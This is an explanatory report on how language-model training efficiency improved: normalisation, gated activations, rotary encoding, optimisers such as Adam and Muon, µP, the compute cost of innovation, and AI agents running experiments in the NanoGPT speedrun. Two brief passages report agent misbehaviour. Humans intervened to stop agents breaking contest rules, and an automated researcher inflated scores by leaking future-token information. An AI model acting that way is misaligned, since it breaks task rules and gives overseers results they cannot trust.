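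### Layer normalisation and where to put it

Batch normalisation makes the result for one example depend on the others in its batch, which is awkward for texts of different lengths. In 2016 Ba, Kiros and Hinton introduced *layer normalisation*, which takes the average and variance over all the numbers that represent one word, so examples no longer affect each other. It fixed a known fault, so it counts as diagnosed. RMSNorm, from 2019, came from the hypothesis that rescaling matters and subtracting the average doesn't. The small gain of 1.09× that Gundlach and colleagues measured is consistent with this.

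Moving the normalisation made a larger difference. The 2017 Transformer normalises after each shortcut addition, an arrangement called *post-norm*, and trains reliably only with a warmup of the learning rate. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that a post-norm Transformer scored about 34 BLEU on German-to-English translation with a warmup and 8.45 without. With a warmup of 500 steps, doubling the learning rate cut the score from 31.16 to 2.77. Plain gradient descent also needed the warmup, which counts against earlier suggestions that it compensates for a weakness of the Adam optimiser.

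Xiong and colleagues then calculated the size of the gradients at the start of training, in a simplified Transformer with one attention head that initially gives every word equal weight. With post-norm, the gradients near the output layer are large, so a high learning rate makes training unstable. With *pre-norm*, which normalises the input to each operation and leaves the shortcut unnormalised, the gradients have a reasonable size throughout. They concluded that a pre-norm Transformer shouldn't need a warmup, and confirmed this on two translation tasks and on BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words. Pre-norm models reached similar final scores in much less training time.

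The analysis made a correct prediction, but pre-norm came first. Xiong and colleagues list several systems that already used pre-norm, and other researchers had proposed it to make deeper Transformers easier to train. When OpenAI adopted it for GPT-2 in 2019, it compared the change to He and colleagues' 2016 reordering of residual networks, which also removed other operations from the shortcut. The gradient explanation is also disputed. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) describes a later study which found that post-norm encoders don't have unbalanced gradients. That study attributes instability to post-norm's heavier reliance on what each block adds to the shortcut, which makes small weight changes cause large output changes.

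Pre-norm is best labelled "diagnosed", because of the residual-network analysis and the known trouble with deep Transformers. It gave the largest gain of any single component in the ablations, 1.87×. Some of that gain may come from tuning, because post-norm Transformers are much more sensitive to their hyperparameters and the ablations covered only a few learning rates for each version.

### Gated activations

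After each attention operation, a Transformer passes every word separately through a small two-layer network. In the original design, the first layer computes sums, an activation function changes them, and the second layer combines the results. A *gated linear unit* computes two sets of sums and multiplies them entry by entry, so that one set controls how much of the other gets through. Dauphin and colleagues introduced it in 2016 for convolutional networks, to help gradients pass through them. Learned gates date back to the LSTM.

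Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, put gated units into the Transformer and tried several functions for the gate. The most widely used version is SwiGLU:

output = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂

Here x is the list of numbers for one word, W, V and W₂ are weights, and ⊗ multiplies entry by entry. Swish(z) is z/(1 + e^−z), a function that an automated search had found. A gated layer has three sets of weights instead of the original two, so Shazeer made it a third narrower to keep the number of parameters and the amount of arithmetic the same.

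SwiGLU and a close relative beat the ungated layers. Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the improvement to "divine benevolence". Google's PaLM, Meta's LLaMA and Alibaba's Qwen later adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), which was still testing which features of the function matter by comparing it with a gate that doesn't keep growing for large positive inputs. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) describes the theoretical reasons for the success of gated units as poorly understood. It looks for them in gating's effect on how evenly gradient descent learns different patterns.

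Gated activations were found by trial and error. Shazeer had a reason to try gates, since they had helped elsewhere, but there was no basis except the scores for preferring one variant over another. The gain is small, at 1.17× in the ablations.

### Rotary position encoding

For attention, the distance between two words usually matters more than their absolute positions. An adjective just before a noun plays much the same role at the start of a page as at the end. Vaswani and colleagues chose sine waves in 2017 partly because they hoped the network would easily learn relative positions from them. In 2021 Jianlin Su and colleagues made this an exact requirement. Kim, Min and Cho (2022), in *TransforMatcher*, set out the derivation. Attention scores two words by taking the dot product of a list called the *query* for one and a list called the *key* for the other. If the words stand at positions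 m and n, the score should depend on position only through m − n:

⟨f_q(x_m, m), f_k(x_n, n)⟩ = g(x_m, x_n, m − n)

Here x_m and x_n are the vectors representing the two words, the functions f_q and f_k build the query and key, and g can be any function.

A query and a key with two numbers each can be drawn as arrows on a flat surface. Their score is their dot product, which depends only on the arrows' lengths and the angle between them. If the query turns by mθ and the key by nθ, where θ is a fixed angle, the lengths stay the same and the angle between them changes by (m − n)θ. With θ = 10°, a query and key at positions 3 and 5 turn by 30° and 50°, and at positions 103 and 105 they turn by 1,030° and 1,050°. The difference is 20° both times, so the same pair of words gets the same score. For longer lists, the method splits the numbers into pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed.

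Rotary encoding was derived from the requirement that position affect attention scores only through the tokens' relative position. A short argument leads from this requirement to the rotation, and checking that the rotation meets it doesn't require training a network. The argument leaves some choices open, such as the rotation speeds, which Su and colleagues took from the sinusoidal encoding of 2017. It also doesn't show that relative position is the right requirement, though earlier experiments with other relative encodings had suggested it was.

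Potts uses position encodings as an example of what interpretability can do. He says researchers found the limits of absolute encodings and designed better ones through "careful study of the Transformer and its learned representations". He names no study, and the derivation of rotary encoding doesn't rely on measurements inside a trained network. His account fits the earlier step better, when people noticed that models with absolute encodings handled long texts badly. Rotary encoding would count as a product of understanding on either account, but it would come from diagnosing problems in existing models on Potts's and from a derivation on Su's.

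Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 44% gain in training efficiency, and cite a 2021 study by Biderman and colleagues that found a gain of 10–30%.

### Adam and its faulty proof

Plain gradient descent uses the same learning rate for every weight. *Adam*, which Kingma and Ba introduced in 2014, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient g and one of the gradient's square:

m_new = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

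v_new = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It then moves the weight by −η·m/√v, with a correction for the first steps. If all the gradients become ten times larger, m and √v both grow tenfold and the step stays the same, so every weight moves at a similar pace whatever the scale of its gradients.

Kingma and Ba supported Adam with a proof that it converges on a class of simple, bowl-shaped problems. In 2018 Reddi, Kale and Kumar showed that the proof was wrong and gave a problem on which Adam ends up at the worst possible answer. In one version, the slope for a weight is 3 on every third step and −1 on the other two. These add up to +1, so the weight should gradually decrease. With a very short memory (β₂ = 0.1), Adam shrinks the large slope more than the small ones. It moves the weight down by about 1.05 units, then up by 0.76 and 0.97, so the weight rises over the three steps.

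The usual setting, β₂ = 0.999, avoids this failure, but Reddi and colleagues showed that for any fixed setting in the normal range, there is another problem on which Adam fails. They also proposed a corrected version, but few people switched to it because Adam already worked well on real networks. AdamW, a variant of Adam, remained the standard optimiser for language models for years.

Researchers still disagree about why Adam helps Transformers. One proposal is that the loss curves far more steeply for some weights than for others, which a single learning rate can't handle. The ablations suggested that batch size may also explain part of Adam's advantage. Adam is hard to label. It combines two existing ideas, momentum and per-weight scaling, and its running average of squares came from a fix for an older method whose steps kept shrinking until learning stalled. Because that fix addressed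 a known fault, Adam counts as diagnosed, though only weakly. The proof shouldn't count as evidence of understanding, because it was wrong and the method didn't depend on it. The measured gain over plain gradient descent was 1.67×.

### Muon

*Muon* treats a layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting them one by one. The layer's gradient is also a matrix, usually strong in a few directions and weak in the rest. Muon makes all the directions equally strong before taking a step.

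This follows from a choice about how to measure the size of a step. Steepest descent looks for the change ΔW that lowers the loss fastest, given a limit on how large ΔW can be. If size means the sum of the squared entries, the answer is ordinary gradient descent. Another measure is the *spectral norm*, the most that a matrix can stretch any input, which limits how much the step can change the layer's output. If the gradient matrix is UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold directions and Σ holds their strengths, the best step under the spectral norm is

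ΔW = −ηUVᵀ

The strengths are now all 1. Computing U and V exactly would be slow, but repeatedly replacing a matrix X with 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX pushes all its strengths towards 1. A strength of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98.

Muon's main idea was derived before it was tried, and its details were found by trial and error. Carlson and colleagues had derived a similar method in 2015. In late September 2024, Bernstein and Newhouse published the steepest-descent argument and suggested the repeated calculation. Days later, in October, Keller Jordan used Muon to set a record in a public contest to train a small copy of GPT-2 as fast as possible. He and others then tuned the formula by experiment, and Bernstein wrote a fuller derivation of the finished method in 2025.

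Muon's gain over AdamW is still unsettled. In February 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that Muon needed only about half as much training compute as AdamW to reach the same loss. Moonshot used a version of Muon that year to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, but nobody has trained the same model with AdamW for comparison. In a September 2025 study, Wen and colleagues at Stanford tuned each optimiser separately and found that the advantage of Muon and similar methods fell from about 1.4× for a model of 100 million parameters to 1.1× for one of 1.2 billion. This conflicts with Moonshot's result and would make Muon a smaller improvement than pre-norm.

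### Why the best settings change with size

The clearest case of theory saving compute is the choice of learning rates and starting weights. A laboratory can try hundreds of settings on a small model but very few on its largest one, so it would like to reuse the small model's best settings. With the usual rules this often fails. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained simple image networks with 256 to 8,192 units per layer. The best learning rate changed by about a factor of ten over that range, and with the best rate for the narrowest network, the widest one trained very poorly or not at all.

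The cause is that random numbers and learned ones add up differently. The usual rules for setting starting weights assume the weights are random. A sum of n random numbers with an average of zero grows only as √n, because positive and negative terms partly cancel. Once training starts, the changes to the weights all respond to the same data, so they push in the same direction and their combined effect grows as n.

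Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that multiplies its input x by n weights U and then combines the results with n weights V, so that f(x) = (V·U)x. Under the usual rules, each U starts with a size of about 1 and each V with about 1/√n, which gives an output of a reasonable size. After one step of training with a learning rate of 1, the output is

f(x) = (V·U + θU·U + θV·V + θ²U·V)x

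where θ depends on the error. U·U is a sum of n squares, all positive, so it is about n. One step therefore changes the output by about 100θ in a network of 100 units, and by about 10,000θ in a network of 10,000.

Lowering the learning rate for every layer stops the explosion, but some layers then hardly learn. In a Transformer, the output scores change more per step as the width grows, while the word embeddings change by the same amount at every width. A learning rate low enough for the outputs of a very wide model barely changes the embeddings, so each kind of layer needs its own rule for setting the learning rate.

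### The maximal-update parametrisation

The *maximal-update parametrisation*, or µP, is a set of such rules, chosen so that every layer learns at about the same pace at any width. In the tiny network, V starts at a size of about 1/n, its learning rate is 1/n, and the learning rate for U is n. The U·U term is then θ·(1/n)·n = θ. The V·V term is also θ, because the sum of n squares of size 1/n² is 1/n, which gives θ·n·(1/n). The first step therefore changes the output by a similar amount whether the network has 100 units or 10,000.

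The table shows what the rules require when a Transformer trained with Adam becomes 16 times wider. The usual rules give all three kinds of weight the same learning rate.

| Weights | Starting variance, usual rules | Starting variance, µP | Adam learning rate, µP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Hidden layers | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Output layer | 1/16 | 1/256 | 1/16 |

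The learning rate for hidden layers falls because Adam moves every weight by a similar amount. If a unit has 16 times as many inputs and all its weights move in a coordinated way, its output changes 16 times as much.

µP also changes the scaling of attention scores. Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by √d_k, on the assumption that queries and keys are unrelated. This is true of random starting weights, but training makes queries and keys related, so the scores grow in proportion to d_k. µP therefore divides by d_k. The 2017 calculation was correct for the start of training and gave the wrong rule for what happens afterwards.

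µP is derived. Greg Yang worked out what happens to networks as their width goes to infinity in a series of theoretical papers before he tested this use of the result. Yang and colleagues also argue that µP is the only set of rules under which the best settings stay the same as width grows. Microsoft's *µTransfer*, a blog post about the work, describes a check of this claim, in which the researchers varied the rules gradually between the usual ones and µP. Only µP kept the best learning rate fixed. Practitioners had found parts of the answer by trial, though. Colin Raffel, who helped create Google's T5 language model, remarked that µP gives a theoretical explanation for some of the tricks in that model.

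### What transferring the settings saves

The procedure is to build the large model by µP's rules, tune a small version of it, and copy the settings to the large one. On a translation task, Yang and colleagues compared this with tuning a model of 40 million parameters directly, giving both methods the same compute. That was enough to try 5 settings on the full model, or 64 on a model a quarter as wide. They repeated each search 25 times.

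| Method | Settings tried | BLEU, 25th percentile | BLEU, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning the full model | 5 | 33.62 | 35.00 |
| Copying from the small model, usual rules | 64 | Training diverged | Training diverged |
| Copying from the small model, µP | 64 | 35.27 | 35.33 |

Microsoft researchers tuned BERT-large, which has 350 million parameters, by trying 256 hyperparameter settings on a model of 13 million parameters. The search used about as much compute as training BERT-large once, and Microsoft estimates that this cut tuning compute about tenfold. The large model's test loss was 1.683, compared with 1.731 for an already well-tuned version.

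The largest test, run with OpenAI, used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers tuned the settings on a model 168 times smaller, with 40 million parameters, using only 7% of the compute needed to train the large one. Trained with those settings, the large model had a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 with the original settings, and did about as well overall as the original GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained every size of GPT-3 on the same amount of text, so the 13-billion-parameter model took about twice the compute, which suggests a gain of up to 2×.

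That estimate is generous to µP because the retrained baseline used a different position encoding by mistake, and the µP model needed more precise arithmetic to avoid numerical failures. The µP model also did worse than the baseline on one test, predicting the last word of a passage after seeing several examples. The small translation experiments are better controlled, but they show a saving in the search for settings and only a slight gain in quality.

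The usual estimates of algorithmic progress mostly miss savings in tuning. They count only the compute used in the final training run, so reducing the search for good settings from four full runs' worth of compute to a fraction of one would show up only through the lower loss from better settings. The ablations in small Transformers can't detect even that improvement, because the researchers could tune those models directly.

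### Limits and use

The theory covers only width. Yang and colleagues found by experiment that settings also transfer across depth, batch size, text length and training time, as long as the small model isn't too small. Transfer across depth worked only with pre-norm, and even then the best size for the starting weights didn't transfer well. µP doesn't cover settings that prevent overfitting, such as dropout, which depend on the amount of data as well as on the model. The researchers also couldn't explain why the best settings stop changing at a width where the model is still improving, although the method relies on this.

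µP doesn't remove trial and error either. The researchers chose the settings for the small models by random search, so the theory made the search cheaper without replacing it. Gundlach and colleagues handled the same problem in a fitted way, with their line for the learning rate.

There is little evidence about whether leading models use µP. In Imbue's interview, Simon said laboratories used µP a lot "around the GPT-4, GPT-5 era" and that various forms of it are now part of how people think about scaling. He is a theorist who admires the method, and he wasn't describing any company's records. OpenAI helped test µP but publishes little about how it trains its main models. The chip company Cerebras said it used µP for a family of open models in 2023. When Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, it described a technique called MetaP that, like µP, sets the learning rate and starting scale of each layer,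 but it gave too little detail to show how closely the two are related.

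## What search by experiment costs, and what automated search has found

The usual estimates of algorithmic progress leave out the compute used for tuning and for every other experiment behind an innovation, including the ones that failed. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated part of that compute.

### The price of an innovation

Barnett chose two open models whose developers had described their training in detail, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and listed 36 pretraining innovations that they use. For each innovation, he estimated the total FLOP used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it, and recorded the speed of the hardware. For the Transformer, he estimated 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips.

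Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP. Most of these do the same arithmetic more efficiently, so the researchers only had to check that it ran faster. The rest took from 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, for a way of computing attention with less memory, to almost 4 × 10²³, for training a model to predict several future tokens at once. The table gives Barnett's figures for five innovations, next to the labels their histories suggest.

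| Innovation | Year | Label | FLOP in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | Diagnosed | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| SwiGLU | 2020 | Searched | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Rotary encoding | 2021 | Derived | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Chinchilla scaling | 2022 | Fitted | 1.05 × 10²³ |
| Data selection in *DataComp-LM* | 2024 | Searched | 1.25 × 10²³ |

The derived and diagnosed innovations took the least compute. Rotary encoding took about a sixth as much as SwiGLU, although it came a year later. Chinchilla scaling took about 2,600 times as much as the Transformer. Barnett's figure for Chinchilla seems to cover only the sweep of smaller models, because the final Chinchilla model alone took over five times that amount.

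Part of this difference comes from when the work was done. Barnett found that the compute behind a new innovation grew about 2.5× a year (95% interval 1.9–3.4×), excluding nine innovations that used almost none. Over the nearly five years between the Transformer and Chinchilla, that growth would account for a factor of about 85, which leaves a factor of about 30 to explain. It makes sense that fitting a law to 400 training runs takes far more compute than confirming an argument with a few runs, but five cases are too few to establish a rule.

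Barnett was studying whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by limiting compute. He found that about half of the innovations would have been possible with no more FLOP than it took to train GPT-2, and about half would have been possible on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. By his table, only about 13 of the 36 fit under both limits. For example, several methods of splitting a training run across many chips used almost no FLOP but needed hardware equal to between 16 and 480 H100s.

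All these figures understate how much compute the researchers used, because papers rarely report failed experiments. The Transformer's figure of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP excludes most of the "countless" variants that Niki Parmar tried. But Barnett also notes that researchers with less compute might have used it more efficiently, so his figures aren't the minimum an innovation requires.

### What laboratories spend apart from final runs

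Companies' accounts include spending on failed experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated for Epoch AI the share of three companies' research and development compute that went to the final training runs of released models. It was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock exchange.

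OpenAI therefore spent about nine dollars on other research compute for every dollar it spent on final runs. The OpenAI estimate is rough because, as Epoch AI explains, it relies on press reports of investor documents, which included projections for the last quarter, and assumes that the reported research cost was spread over two years. The MiniMax figure depends on one video model whose cost is very uncertain, and leaving that model out lowers the share to about 12%.

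The other 77–90% is an upper limit on spending on trial and error, because it also covers synthetic data, models that are never released and experiments that test ideas someone had derived. Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle more often during experiments, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending.

### Handing the search to a program

Researchers began automating this kind of search on a large scale around 2016. In *neural architecture search*, a program proposes a network, trains it, and uses the score to decide what to propose next. Zoph and Le at Google had a program try 12,800 networks on CIFAR-10, using 800 graphics processors at a time. The best network had an error rate of 3.65%, about the same as the best human designs.

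Li and Talwalkar asked in 2019 how much the searching itself contributed. They picked designs at random from the same set and stopped training the unpromising ones early. This did at least as well as ENAS, a leading search method, on two standard tests, one for image networks and one for recurrent language models. Much of the credit therefore belongs to the people who defined the set, since a random choice can be hard to beat once the options have been narrowed to sensible designs.

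EfficientNet, the network behind Hernandez and Brown's 44× efficiency gain, is the best-known success of automated search. In 2019, Tan and Le found its basic design with a search that balanced accuracy against computation, using blocks that people had invented for earlier networks. The best network of 2018 had already reached 25×, so EfficientNet added at most about 1.8×, and some of that came from changes other than the search. Engineers still use EfficientNet for images, but the Evolved Transformer, its counterpart among language models, lost its advantage at scale.

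A 2017 search by Ramachandran, Zoph and Le found Swish, an activation function now used mainly inside SwiGLU. Their program built activation functions out of simple operations and tested candidates on a small image network. The larger sets it searched had about 10¹² members, far too many to test in full. Replacing ReLU with Swish then raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 to 0.9 points in two large networks. Other researchers had proposed the same function a year earlier without a search.

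The optimiser Lion came from a search over whole programs. In 2023 Chen and colleagues at Google started from AdamW, changed its code at random, and kept the versions that trained small models best. The search took the equivalent of about 3,000 days on one of Google's TPU chips. Lion moves every weight by the same amount and uses the running average of gradients only to choose the direction, so it needs half as much extra memory as AdamW. Chen and colleagues reported that it saved up to 5× the compute when pretraining on a large set of images, but was only about as good as AdamW for language models. A few public language models have used it, including MosaicML's MPT-7B.

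### An itemised record of small improvements

The *NanoGPT speedrun*, the contest in which Muon first set a record, provides an unusually complete history of a search by people. Contestants try to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 on web text as fast as they can on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31× speedup.

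METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, used an AI coding tool to help classify every record. Ideas taken directly from a paper or library gave a 6.7× speedup, ideas adapted by contestants gave 3.0×, and ideas invented for the contest gave 1.6×, or about 55%, 32% and 14% of the total on a log scale. METR also judged how hard each idea was to spot. Changes it called shallow or moderate, such as a software upgrade or a new batch-size schedule, gave about 21× of the 31× total speedup.

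These categories don't correspond to the four labels. For example, rotary encoding is a derived innovation but counts as an import here. Contestants who mostly import techniques can therefore rely on other people's understanding, so the record shows only that they did little deriving themselves.

The 31× speedup is measured in time, so it includes gains from faster code. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from 2025 with a rough estimate of the seconds each one saved. The estimates add up to about 19 seconds for the ten machine-learning changes and about 9 seconds for the six engineering changes, such as a faster library for attention.

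The gains are slower when measured in FLOP. METR cites separate estimates by Whitfill and Gundlach that training efficiency on this task has improved by 1.6–1.7× a year since OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019, well below the estimates for language models in general. One likely reason is that the task uses a small, fixed model, which hardly benefits from improvements that depend on scale.

### Agents that edit training code

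Language models can now propose the changes to test. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, a language model suggests edits to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions are edited further. Google reported that AlphaEvolve made one matrix-multiplication routine 23% faster, which cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. Like Barnett's nine cheap innovations, this speedup leaves the arithmetic of training unchanged, so it saves time and money without reducing FLOP.

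Karpathy's *autoresearch*, from March 2026, gives an AI agent the code for training a small model and lets it edit the code, run experiments of at most five minutes each and keep the changes that help. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made a larger model train 11% faster. Garry's List shows part of the log of another session, in which the agent kept 15 changes from 83 experiments. Most of these changes adjusted settings, such as a smaller batch, a longer final decay of the learning rate and a higher learning rate for the embeddings.

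The company Prime Intellect ran larger experiments on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps and allows changes only to the optimiser, its schedule and the starting weights. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. The best result was 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990.

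The runs took about 14,000 hours on H200 chips, each of which can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips ran at a third of that speed, the agents used about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, some 400 times Barnett's figure for the Transformer. They finished 2% ahead of a record whose ideas they could read. People stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but also to restart an agent or stop it from breaking the rules.

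In August 2026 Prime Intellect repeated the test with 18 models and no internet access. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs that started from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps; the best human claim at the time was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps after almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%, and most of the other models closed less than 30%. Two runs of the same model ended about 54 steps apart after a day, so the order of the mid-ranked models means little.

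In other tests, agents were much further behind people. *NanoGPT-Bench*, from the company Intology, found that agents recovered 9.3% of human progress on the speedrun, though it gave them less than three days and used different models. METR estimated in July 2026 that each further 1% improvement on the speedrun takes very roughly $2,500 of human labour, and that the agents it tested were better value than people only up to a budget of between $0 and $3,000. In June, Wang (2026) reported that a system from the company Recursive had cut the main record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, a gain of 3%.

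### Tuning, recombination and new ideas

Nearly everything the agents kept was either tuning or a known technique. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives a typical example. Claude Sonnet 4.5's idea for training a small GPT was to lower weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, from 0.1170 to 0.0210 when training is 59.65% complete, and to set the warmup to 197 steps. The language model gave reasons for some of the changes, such as heavier smoothing late in training, but no theory would give numbers like these, so they can only have come from trial and error.

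In one stage of a May experiment, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. Without the check, both set records again by combining published methods, including several variants of Muon. The August runs, which had no internet access, also produced no fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect can't tell whether this is because of the contest or the models. The rules let agents change only the optimiser and its settings, which may leave little room for new methods.

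Bolder changes seem to help more in fields that have had less tuning. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) ran an agent on 20 scientific benchmarks, then ran it again allowed only to tune settings. On Mars-Bench, a test on images of Mars, the unrestricted agent's gain was 46.4 and the tuning-only gain was 4.3, because the unrestricted agent had replaced the underlying network. Half of the 20 baselines had been tuned by their makers, which may be why further tuning helped so little. Replacing the network was still recombination, since people had already found the better network.

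Some reported gains aren't real. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) warns that when its automated researcher ran on older models, it often got impressive language-model scores by letting information about later words leak into the prediction.

### Diagnosis or more attempts

Prime Intellect published the agents' full logs from August, which show how the better ones got ahead. Fable 5 and Opus 5 led whether the budget was measured in hours, number of experiments or length of output, so they weren't winning just by trying more. Most models came up with similar ideas, but the weaker ones dropped an idea after one bad run or a crash caused by their own code. The stronger ones repeated doubtful results, retested old failures whenever the recipe changed, and removed parts that had stopped helping. Such careful experimenting would still count as search.

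There are also a few clear cases in which a model diagnosed a fault. Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, tried SOAP, an optimiser that rotates the gradients before applying Adam's method, and got a loss of 4.79, against about 3.31 with Muon. It reproduced the fault on a toy problem and measured SOAP's steps to be almost at right angles to the gradient. The fault was in how the code carried one running average from one rotation to the next. Fixing this lowered the loss to 3.57, still worse than Muon's, and K3 gave up on SOAP.

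K3 also tried to improve Muon by calculation. The standard version of Muon's repeated formula left the strengths in a gradient matrix between 0.68 and 1.13 instead of at 1. K3 worked out coefficients that brought them within 0.1% of 1. The loss was 3.289 with the new coefficients and 3.287 with the standard ones, a difference small enough to be noise. The extra precision didn't help, which suggests that the argument behind Muon explains only part of why it works.

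Prime Intellect says that agents made such small simulations only occasionally, but that the simulations often led to a better understanding of the method. *AI4AI-Bench* (Vaughan, 2026) instead tests whether coding agents can improve training algorithms, and reports that all the exceptional solutions were based on evidence the agent had observed. Those solutions fit the label "diagnosed" better than "derived".

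There is too little evidence to judge most other automated gains. Four speedrun records up to April 2026 are each credited to an AI agent and a person. One of those agents found that compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, a bug that people had missed. METR rates all four contributions as shallow to moderate, but notes that recent human records look much the same. Nobody has disclosed how many attempts failed, how much compute the agents used or how closely people directed them.

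Anthropic has an internal task in which its models speed up the code that trains a small language model. It reports that the average speedup rose from about 3× in May 2025 to about 52× in April 2026. The task runs on ordinary processors and is scored on how fast the code runs, so the 52× is not a gain in training compute. Here too, outsiders can't tell without the logs how much of the speedup came from finding what slowed the code down and how much from trying one rewrite after another.

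## What inspecting trained networks has added

A few AI agents in the speedrun found a fault by measuring what an optimiser was doing. Interpretability researchers look for such faults inside trained networks. Potts thinks interpretability has already produced better models, while his critics doubt that it has produced even one major advance.

### The claim and the challenge

Potts wrote his August 2025 essay for a meeting on the future of interpretability, partly to answer colleagues who say interpretability research isn't leading to improvements. His examples of improvements include an image classifier from 2013, two language-model designs called H3 and BASED, "register" tokens in vision models, and many that came from studying attention. He said a full list would be very long.

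Sceptics had asked for such examples two years earlier. In spring 2023 Nate Soares's post *Request*, on the forum LessWrong, asked people to stop advancing the frontier of AI capabilities and suggested that they work out why current systems perform so well instead. One reader replied that the two activities are hard to separate, because a good interpretability tool is also a debugging tool. Another asked for "one example of a substantial state-of-the-art advance" that such research had decisively influenced, and claimed that it had added almost nothing to capabilities. Someone suggested Hyena, a new alternative to attention whose inventors had cited interpretability research, if it performed as well as its paper claimed.

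In a later thread on the post *a rocket interpretability analogy*, the commenter leogao wrote that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a "major counterfactual contribution to capabilities". leogao also warned against judging a technique by the papers that introduce it. Gundlach and colleagues found that inventors tend to report larger gains than later comparisons show, which supports that warning.

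Inspecting a network made a counterfactual contribution to an improvement only if the inspection came first and people wouldn't soon have found the improvement anyway.

Potts's earliest example meets the first condition. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus traced the activity of units in an AlexNet-style network back to the pixels that caused it. The first layer responded mostly to very fine or very coarse patterns, and the second layer showed distortions because the first sampled the image too sparsely. They replaced filters 11 pixels wide and 4 pixels apart with filters 7 pixels wide and 2 pixels apart, and the new network beat AlexNet on ImageNet. The denser sampling also took more arithmetic per image, so the improvement wasn't purely a gain in efficiency. GoogLeNet and other designs overtook it the next year.

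### Induction heads and state-space models

In 2022 Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described *induction heads*, attention heads that complete repeated patterns. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again, an induction head gives a high weight to the word that followed the first "Marie", which makes "Curie" a more likely next word. Olsson and colleagues argued that these heads account for most of a Transformer's ability to learn from its input text.

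Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used this result to study a rival design, the *state-space model*. Like a recurrent network, it carries a memory of fixed size from word to word:

x_i = A·x_{i−1} + B·u_i

y_i = C·x_i + D·u_i

Here u_i is the input at word i, x_i is the memory, y_i is the output, and A, B, C and D are grids of numbers. A state-space model needs far less computation than attention on long texts, because its computation grows almost in proportion to the length. But state-space models were worse than Transformers at predicting text, and Fu and colleagues wanted to know why.

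They gave small models two tests based on what induction heads do. In the induction test, a model had to recall which letter had followed a special marker earlier in a sequence. In the recall test, it saw pairs such as a–2, c–4, b–3 and d–1, then "a" again, and had to answer 2. Guessing would score 5% on the first test and 25% on the second. They also trained models of about 125 million parameters on 50 billion tokens of web text and measured their perplexity.

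| Model | Induction test | Recall test | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D, an older state-space model | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces, another older one | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | Not given | Not given | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | Not given | Not given | 19.6 |

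Fu and colleagues inferred that the older models lacked two abilities. They couldn't reliably store a token that came just after a particular event, or compare tokens at different places in the text. H3 provides both by combining two memories:

output = Q ⊙ M₂(M₁(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are three transformed copies of the input, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The first memory, M₁, holds the last few tokens, and the second, M₂, can hold information until the end of the text. In the recall test, when the model reaches the 2, M₁ still holds the "a" before it, so the first multiplication passes the 2 into M₂. When "a" appears again, the second multiplication passes the 2 to the output.

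H3 fits the label "diagnosed", and it came after the work on induction heads. The size of its gain is harder to judge. By Gundlach and colleagues' curve for the modern Transformer, the improvement from Gated State Spaces to H3 is worth about 3.3× the training compute, though H3 alone is about 1.2× behind the Transformer. With two attention layers added to each, H3 is about 1.6× ahead of the Transformer and Gated State Spaces about 1.5× ahead, so the layer designed from induction heads added only about 1.1× to the best model. These conversions are very rough, because the curve comes from different text and these models trained on about 20 times as many tokens per parameter as is compute-optimal.

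The hybrid also generated text 2.4 times as fast as a Transformer, a saving that training-compute measures don't count.

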